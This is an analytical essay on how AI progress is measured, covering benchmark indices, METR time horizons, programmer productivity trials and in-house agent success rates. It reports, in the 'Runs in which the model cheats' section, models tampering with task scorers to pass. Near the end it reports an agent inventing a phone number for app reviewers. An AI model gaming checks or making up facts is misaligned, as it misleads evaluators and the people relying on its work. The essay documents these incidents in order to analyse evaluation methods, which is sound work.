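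The trend in a combined index depends on its mix of benchmarks. If programming ability grows by 20 points in a year and everything else by 5, an index that gives half its weight to programming will rise by 12.5, and one that gives it a fifth will rise by 8. Nobody chose the ECI's weights on principle, and Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. A single index can therefore describe broad growth fairly well but still mislead a forecaster who cares about one kind of work.

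### Few models, many of them related

The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare people who had answered different questions. Researchers now apply it to individual benchmark questions too, with AI models in place of pupils. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which treats a safe response as a correct answer, notes that a study of people may have thousands of test-takers, whereas an AI study has many questions and few models. With so few models, chance can badly distort a question's estimated difficulty or slope.

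*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how three conditions affect such estimates: small samples of models, very large sets of questions and abilities that do not follow a bell curve. The last condition matters because standard methods often assume a bell curve and pull extreme estimates towards its middle. Frontier models are extreme by definition, so the assumption is most likely to distort their scores, which are the ones forecasters care about.

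*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* discourages implausible values for the questions, then splits the models into two halves, fits the formula to each half separately and compares the results. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and some are trained directly on other models' answers. If GPT-5 is in one half and GPT-5 mini in the other, the results may therefore agree well without providing much independent confirmation. Keeping each model family in the same half would be a harder test.

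The ECI avoids the worst of the shortage by using each benchmark's overall score instead of results on individual questions. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 numbers from 1,324 scores, about five scores for each. Their weakest estimates are for the newest benchmarks, where few models have done well, and they suspect that the method makes these benchmarks look harder than they are.

Between Epoch's edition with data to December 2025 and its 2026 edition, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and o1's rose from 142.3 to 142.7. The score for Llama 3-70B, an older model with fewer results, rose from 119.1 to 122.6. Changes of under a point at the recent frontier are too small to affect the trend, but the early scores that determine the estimated rate of progress before 2024 are much less certain.

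### Over-optimisation inside an index

Combining benchmarks into an index dilutes inflation that affects only a few of them, but not inflation that affects them all. If a developer's model gains 20 points on one leaked test, its average over 20 tests rises by only one point. But if developers across the industry prepare their models more heavily for every test, and this inflates newer models' scores by 6 points more than older models' on each one, the gap between their averages is also inflated by 6 points.

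Ho and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if a leading developer had ever published a result on it, and compared nine such benchmarks from 2024 or later with ten others of similar age. Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. At the measured rates of growth, that is between two and three months of progress, or about 3 ECI points. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference may be due to chance.

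Even if the whole gap had built up in a single year, removing it would lower the growth rate after April 2024 from 0.69 to 0.57 units a year, still well above the earlier 0.35, so inflation of this size could not have caused the acceleration by itself. But the test compares one group with another, so it misses anything that raises scores in both. Developers may tune for benchmarks without publishing their results on them, and practice on one coding test can raise scores on similar tests that nobody announces.

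Ho and colleagues left out software built specially for one benchmark, because including it would have inflated some results. But when a model had results under several settings, they kept the highest, which overstates performance somewhat. Errors in answer keys make models look less capable than they are, because the S-shaped curve assumes that a perfect model would score 100%.

An index built only from tests newer than every model in it would exclude leaked questions, but models could still have trained on similar tasks. To get a long trend, evaluators would have to run old models on those new tests. The oldest models would score close to zero, so their scores would give almost no information about how far apart they are in ability.

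## The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures ability in hours of skilled human work, whereas the ECI's points are arbitrary. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to improvements in reliability, recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

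A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread it as the time a model works unattended, but when a model completes a task, it is usually several times faster than a person.

### From human working times to a horizon

The test's current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of shorter tasks that METR wrote for the test. Each task comes with full instructions, and a program can mark the result. A long task must also be a single piece of work. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system in which each repair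 reveals a new fault.

METR next finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task for faults.

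To test a model, METR chooses a harness and uses a small set of practice tasks to fix obvious problems. The model then attempts each task in the main set six times, within limits on time and tokens. The original study used about eight attempts per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and change the score where necessary.

METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

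*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. The formula has the same form as the one used for the ECI, but uses the logarithm of human working time instead of a difficulty estimated from the models' scores.

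For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% on METR's first version of the test, as tdo (2025) reported at the time in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Going from 137 minutes to 25 takes about 2.45 halvings, so β is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.56. With this value, the formula gives GPT-5's chance of success on tasks of any other length.

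| Human working time | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so it can complete some tasks longer than its horizon and fail some shorter ones. These success rates are also averages over quite different tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

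### The record from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The next table gives 50% horizons from the current version of the test. The first five rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, before a correction that lowered recent values.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
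| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | very wide |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | no upper limit |

METR's Ajeya Cotra quotes the figure for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* and adds that she does not take it literally. The wide intervals around these estimates justify her caution. Opus 4.5's interval runs from about half the estimate to more than twice it, and overlaps heavily with GPT-5's. However, comparisons between models are more reliable than the intervals suggest. The intervals show how much the estimates might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but all the models attempt largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise all their horizons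 together.

The measured rate of growth depends on the first year of data.

| Models released since | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

In the new version, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the period since 2024, which has the fewest models, so one or two unusual releases could distort it most easily. The unchanged figure for the whole period is weaker confirmation than it looks, because METR combined its old estimates for pre-2023 models with the new ones.

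METR compared several curves in its 2025 paper and found that exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise ever faster towards infinity. METR did not use an S-shaped curve because nothing in the data suggested a slowdown, and the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about where it will level off. The comparison used models released up to March 2025, so it could not fully reflect the faster growth that followed.

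For much of 2026, METR's site had no figures for several prominent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it can stand behind. Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements in November with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. This is a third-hand report, but the numbers are plausible. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. Because the newer figure comes from a different set of tasks, some of that growth may reflect the change of test.

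### How revisions and missing tasks move the estimate

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview from the start of January 2026, the host gave Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. By the end of that month, METR had raised its estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model had not changed.

The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. Most of the removed or altered tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models made the trend steeper, cutting the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it acknowledges it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

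METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the old tasks, the new software lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. When METR compared scores task by task, o3 and GPT-4o did better with the old software by a statistically significant margin, but the difference for Sonnet 4.5 could have been chance. On the new tasks, three models got almost the same horizons with either software. The choice of tasks therefore mattered much more than the software.

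In March METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a statistical penalty that keeps a fitted curve away from extreme values. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut equals just over a month of progress, which has little effect on the long trend but matters when someone uses one new model to argue that progress has suddenly sped up.

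A larger uncertainty comes from errors in the human working times. If METR believes that a task takes eight hours and it really takes three, a model's success on it makes long tasks look easier than they are. Many such errors flatten the fitted curve, because they mix easy and hard tasks at every length. A flatter curve reaches 80% success at too short a length. For the most capable models, which still succeed on most of the longest tasks, it also reaches 50% at too great a length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for this could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. The same models' 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%.

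A 30% cut would reduce the task length for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 8.4, and a 60% cut would reduce it to less than 5. If task length doubles every four months, the smaller cut would set the model back by about two months and the larger one by more than five.

The shortage of long tasks makes such errors hard to resolve. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and relies on estimates for the other 26. Even fewer tasks exceed 16 hours, and METR has labelled all measurements above that length unreliable since May. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the set of tasks nearly saturated.

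Suppose a model completes half of ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. The standard error on that success rate is about 16 percentage points. If the model's success rate falls with task length about as steeply as GPT-5's, 16 points correspond to 1.1 doublings of task length, so the model's horizon could easily be 7 hours or 35. Running the model more often on the same ten tasks would help little, because the main uncertainty is whether another ten tasks would have been easier or harder.

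METR leaves out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours when it fits the trend, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software that follows the same rule. This is sensible, since unreliable points should not determine a trend, but it means that the fitted line contains no information about the most capable models. Any part of the line past 16 hours is an extrapolation, and the fit would not show whether progress had sped up or slowed down at the frontier.

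Over-optimisation is easier when a few tasks carry so much weight. *How to game the METR plot*, an online essay, argues that success on a few tasks of eight hours or more, whether through luck or overfitting, can raise a model's horizon considerably. Training on similar cybersecurity or machine-learning problems of the right length could be enough to do this. The essay does not show that any developer has tried to gain such an advantage.

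### Runs in which the model cheats

Cheating here means exploiting the scorer, for instance by tampering with the program that marks the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating, and several people then check the runs that either method flags. They still have to decide what score a run deserves. That decision would greatly affect the success rate if, for example, ten runs on 16-hour tasks produced four honest successes, four cases of cheating and two honest failures.

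| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 10 hours |
| Leave out | 67% | 37 hours |
| Count as successes | 80% | 88 hours |

The horizons assume the same slope as in the GPT-5 example. The success rate doubles between the first row and the last, but the horizon grows ninefold, because on a shallow curve a moderate change in success rate corresponds to a very large change in task length.

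METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. The lowest figure would place Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, a model several months older, while the highest would make its horizon more than 20 times as long as Opus 4.6's. If horizons double every four months, the gap between those two figures represents about a year and a half of progress. The two higher figures are also far beyond the longest tasks on which METR trusts its measurements.

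No single rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats is right in every case. Counting a cheating run as a success inflates the score, since the model gets credit for work it did not do. Counting it as a failure is too strict if the model could have finished the task honestly but found a quicker way. Leaving it out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is probably too generous because a model has more reason to cheat on tasks it finds hard. Evaluators could block the exploit and run the task again. This would give a better answer, but it would take more time and the model might find another exploit.

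How cheating is scored affects the trend in time horizons as well as the horizon of a single model. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, growth looks too fast when cheating counts as success and can look too slow when it counts as failure.

### Unrealistic tasks and the people METR timed

In his essay against the METR graph, Nathan Witkin complains that the tasks are unlike real work. METR largely agrees. Its tasks are less open-ended than real work and need no knowledge of earlier conversations or of a particular codebase. In METR's original study, AI did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, AI did substantially worse when METR judged results as a whole instead of by an automatic test. METR therefore rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate every job.

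METR defends the trend, having found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons themselves differed. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon on messy work is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, and horizons double every four months, messy work follows the same trend about 13 months behind. If the horizon on messy work grows more slowly, the lag keeps increasing. Other automatically marked tests cannot settle which is true, because they share the fault that Witkin describes. Records of real work can, and the early ones are sobering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026.

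Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR replies that they were skilled professionals, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This reply addresses their competence, but not the size of the sample or how well it represents the people who normally do such work.

METR thinks its times are probably too long. The people it hires are new to each task, so it recommends treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. The times could also be too short for a typical professional, because only successful attempts count and slower people may be more likely to give up.

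Errors that grow with the length of the task would distort the estimated doubling time, and this is a real risk because METR has human times for so few of the long tasks. Suppose its figures are right for one-hour tasks but double the true values for 16-hour ones. If the measured horizon rose from one hour to 16 hours over 16 months, it would seem to have doubled four times, or once every four months. The true horizon would have risen to only eight hours, which is three doublings at more than five months each.

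In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR says the slope of the long-run trend matters more than the exact horizon of any one model, and it still stands by that slope. It also concedes that making tasks and timing people is so expensive that it did only enough for a sufficiently solid result, which leaves too little data for some finer analyses. The argument about slope is a fair defence of the seven-month doubling time, which is based on growth from a few seconds to several hours. A twofold error at the end of such a long rise changes the slope very little. The argument is much weaker for the 89-day figure, which comes from a shorter period and depends more on the long tasks.

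### The 50% bar and the use of human time

Gary Marcus objects that the 50% bar is too low for most practical purposes, especially when checking the result takes nearly as long as doing the work. METR also reports horizons at an 80% success rate, which are much shorter. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, while its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours.

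METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, users who need a higher success rate would see the same progress, but later. At one doubling every four months, the 80% horizon of GPT-5's successors would take about ten months, or two and a half doublings, to reach GPT-5's 50% horizon.

Nobody has tested that reply at the success rates many businesses need. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. A fitted curve cannot replace the missing data, because different curves give different answers. For GPT-5, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposes a different curve, in which an AI has the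 same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. With the same 50% horizon, Ord's curve gives 2 minutes at 99%, four times as long as METR's. It also gives 44 minutes at 80%, where METR measured 25, so METR's curve fits GPT-5 better.

Marcus's other objection, that human working time is a poor measure of difficulty, has some force. Some puzzles about space or simple physics that people solve at a glance are hard for AI, and AI can do some things in moments that would take a person extremely long. Ord points out these exceptions but still thinks METR is measuring something real, because such different tasks produce such a clear trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, supports this for the tasks in the test. Human time generally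 predicts well how hard those tasks are for AI, though the relationship has a noticeable kink for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. The result does not extend to other kinds of work, because METR chose a kind of task that suits the measure.

METR's November update partly addresses these criticisms because it includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who had called for more open-ended evaluations, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results. Such tasks take a lot of work to mark because a person has to judge each answer,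 and experts may disagree about the score.

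## Evidence from real work

Several groups have studied AI where people already use it, to avoid the artificiality of benchmarks. They have timed programmers working with and without AI, asked the people who run software projects whether they would accept its code, counted what developers produce, and examined records of AI agents working inside AI companies. Nearly all of these studies concern programming or AI research, so they don't cover most occupations.

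### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took about two hours each, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

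Earlier field studies found that AI raised output by 14 to 51%, but they measured output by counting lines of code or pull requests, the packages of changes that programmers submit to a project, or similar units. AI can raise these counts without more work getting done, for instance by making code wordier or leading people to split one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having the programmers define each task before the coin flip and then comparing the total time each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

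The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning 38%.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it is unclear whether AI made much difference to these programmers' speed. It is clearer that they misjudged its effect, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they believed AI gave them. Becker and colleagues tested 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. Many of the factors they found evidence for are specific to the setting, and they warn against concluding that AI is useless elsewhere. These programmers knew their projects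 extremely well, and other studies have usually found that AI helps less experienced workers most.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
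| Second trial, programmers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the original group went from 19% slower to 18% faster, though the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes it as essentially unchanged. Both later confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI now helps.

The trial ran into difficulty because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who did told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. AI would save 25% of the total time. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks AI helps with, the trial will show a saving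 of only 8%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tasks without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others ran AI agents while they worked on something else, and then found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR thinks AI probably saved more time than its estimates show. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, supports this. AI saved 6% of the time over the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten a lot. Programmers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, so the tasks they held back from the experiment were probably ones where it would have saved more time than average.

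Other designs also have problems. Assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from picking tasks, but it would make recruitment harder still and require more participants to detect the same effect. Giving everyone the same assigned tasks would avoid both problems, but it would bring back much of the artificiality the trial was meant to avoid.

The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within a year is consistent with growing AI ability, but the second trial is too compromised to show how fast it is growing.

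### Code that passes the tests but not the review

During the first trial, the best models could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Experienced programmers still gained little from them, perhaps partly because passing a benchmark's tests is easier than getting code accepted into a project.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported on a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and the solutions came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted, and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each solution. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided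 the models' acceptance rates by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic marking. Some rejections were for style or ignoring the project's conventions, but in other cases the code broke something else or did not fix the problem.

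METR does not regard this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style faults. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models, and the original fixes changed only about 17 lines on average. In an earlier, smaller METR review of one model on 18 tasks, the average was over 500 lines.

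METR counted any solution that failed the automatic tests as one that maintainers would reject. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 of the problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid code. But OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found far more such tests among the problems that models often fail, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

For forecasts, it matters more whether the gap is growing. METR also estimated how much more slowly the models improved under human review, in percentage points a year.

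| Sample | Average gap | Slower improvement under review | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 a year | 5.5 |
| Only models that led at release | 20.6 | 4.1 a year | 12.1 |
| Sphinx project only | 23.3 | 21.4 a year | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn project only | 18.3 | −12.1 a year | 10.0 |

The gap is about the same size in every row, but some estimates show it growing and others show it shrinking. METR says there is only weak evidence that progress is slower when measured by human review. The study therefore shows that SWE-bench scores overstate how much usable code a model produces unaided, but not that they overstate how fast models are improving.

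In one comparison, however, the tests understated progress. Of the 95 problems in the sample, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, on 63. The maintainers found that the quality of the code had also improved, which the tests could not detect.

### More code, fewer finished products

Researchers can count what programmers produce in their normal work instead of running trials. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests per developer had reached 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match. If the 180% and 30% increases applied to the same programmers, each release would now involve about twice as much coding activity as before.

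Part of the extra code may be the kind of padding that Becker and colleagues worried about. The rest may be delayed because someone has to review, test and repair it. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. Faros sells software to managers with such problems, so independent confirmation would be useful.

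Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, asked how much more research that implies. The answer depends on how far code can make up for a shortage of everything else that research needs. One common formula in economics is

research = code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the importance of code. If other work stays the same and *s* is one half, eight times as much code yields 2.8 times as much research. If *s* is one third, it yields twice as much. If the new code is also twice as wordy as the old, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the two results fall to 2 and 1.6.

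Kwa tried several such models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion, and only Claude has checked the mathematics. The assumption about quality most needs evidence, given the faults that maintainers found in AI code.

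### How often agents succeed at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI published the first figures from its own research staff on whether coding agents did what they were asked, which a count of code does not show. An AI classifier judged from the agents' records whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and grouped the rest by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once.

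The November update gave the rates at which agents completed tasks on their own. OpenAI reports that from March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied even more with the kind of work than with its length. The second and fourth rows below come from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

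| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Rates differ less between broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

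OpenAI warns that some of the rise since March may come from changes in what its researchers hand over to agents. Suppose the agents' work consists of monitoring tasks, where they succeed 80% of the time, and difficult coding tasks, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the work to half, the overall success rate rises from 36% to about 53% without any improvement in the agents. Something like this may have happened, because OpenAI's September data show that technical help and monitoring, which agents do best, were among the uses that grew most between January and August.

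The mix of tasks can also become harder as people come to trust agents with more difficult jobs, and the success rate then understates the improvement. OpenAI saw its researchers delegate more high-level and longer tasks over the year. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this, since two three-hour tasks may differ greatly in difficulty. Monthly success rates for each kind of work would largely show how much agents have improved.

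OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. To keep them for three months, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Such answers are weaker evidence than measured results, because programmers in the METR trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had not. The researchers still do most of the thinking. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but some working on pretraining said they had developed ideas with an agent.

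### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts the company data into time horizons and compares them with those from benchmarks. He finds that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it gives no rate of growth.

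The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are estimates. Few recent models have a reliable time horizon from METR, so he converts their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index using a rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon. The resulting horizons are about nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure, and about six hours, 41 times Google's. The conversion adds uncertainty because it extends the rule beyond the models it was derived from. If Naam had used the four hours on METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, the gap to OpenAI's figure would have been 15-fold, though Mythos is an older model from another company.

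Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and experts may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would need, OpenAI would count the same work as a much shorter task than METR would. Naam accepts this and replies that his gaps are larger than tenfold. They are, but a full tenfold correction would reduce them to a factor of only 3.3 at OpenAI and about 4 at Google. When horizons double every four months, a factor of 3.3 is about seven months of progress.

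The comparison also depends on the 80% threshold. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check if we use the same kind of curve as METR and treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon inside OpenAI doubled about every five months. That is faster than the seven-month doubling Kwa and colleagues first found on METR's benchmark tasks, and a little slower than the more recent pace. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which is consistent with Naam's finding that in-house progress at 80% has been much slower than forecast. METR's newer tasks reportedly give GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of about a working week, 18 times the October figure. A tenfold difference in timing would explain most of that gap.

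The 80% figures in this check are fragile because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones measured. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by less than ten minutes. OpenAI charted several task lengths, so Naam had more data than the two lengths used here. Still, success at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer, so small errors in the success rates cause large errors in the horizon.

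One would also expect a shallow curve if success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. An agent that usually fails at one kind of coding will fail at short jobs of that kind as well as long ones, which lowers its 80% horizon however well it does on other work. Users who need reliable help with everything would then see much slower progress than users who can choose what to delegate.

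Naam's evidence is therefore strong against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job that an AI company can safely hand over. It is weaker support for his claim that progress is slower than the benchmarks suggest, which depends on the 80% horizon being accurate and the mix of tasks having stayed much the same. OpenAI itself doubts that the mix stayed the same.

### Watching an agent do one long job

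Kapoor and colleagues argue that average success rates are a poor measure of what the best agents can do. Their open-world evaluations use tasks that would take a person days or weeks, and people may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested.

Kapoor and colleagues expect benchmarks to overstate ability, partly because training now resembles testing so closely that some platforms serve for both. Optimising for higher scores can even make a model worse in practice. For example, a model that always guesses will do better on multiple-choice medical questions, but a doctor needs to know when the model is unsure.

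Benchmarks can also understate ability, because an evaluator with hundreds of tasks cannot give each one a large budget or have someone on hand to deal with a broken website. Average scores also obscure the best case, which matters to Kapoor and colleagues because what an agent can do today under favourable conditions may soon be common.

In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing the app was easier than publishing it, which required the agent to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through its review. The agent succeeded and needed avoidable help only once, when it forgot where it had stored some login details. The job cost about $1,000. Development took only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone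 number for the reviewers. This was visible in the record of its work, but a test that only checked whether the app appeared in the store would have missed it.

One success in one attempt shows that an agent can do the job, but even an agent that succeeds only one time in ten will sometimes succeed on its first try. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests cannot rank models. The tests are also a poor way to measure a trend, because the internet changes between tests. An agent that publishes an app next year may do so because it found a better guide online. Their survey of similar projects found that agents could stay on track through long programming jobs but remained unreliable at using a computer through its screen, where their time horizons were 10 to 100 times shorter than on text.

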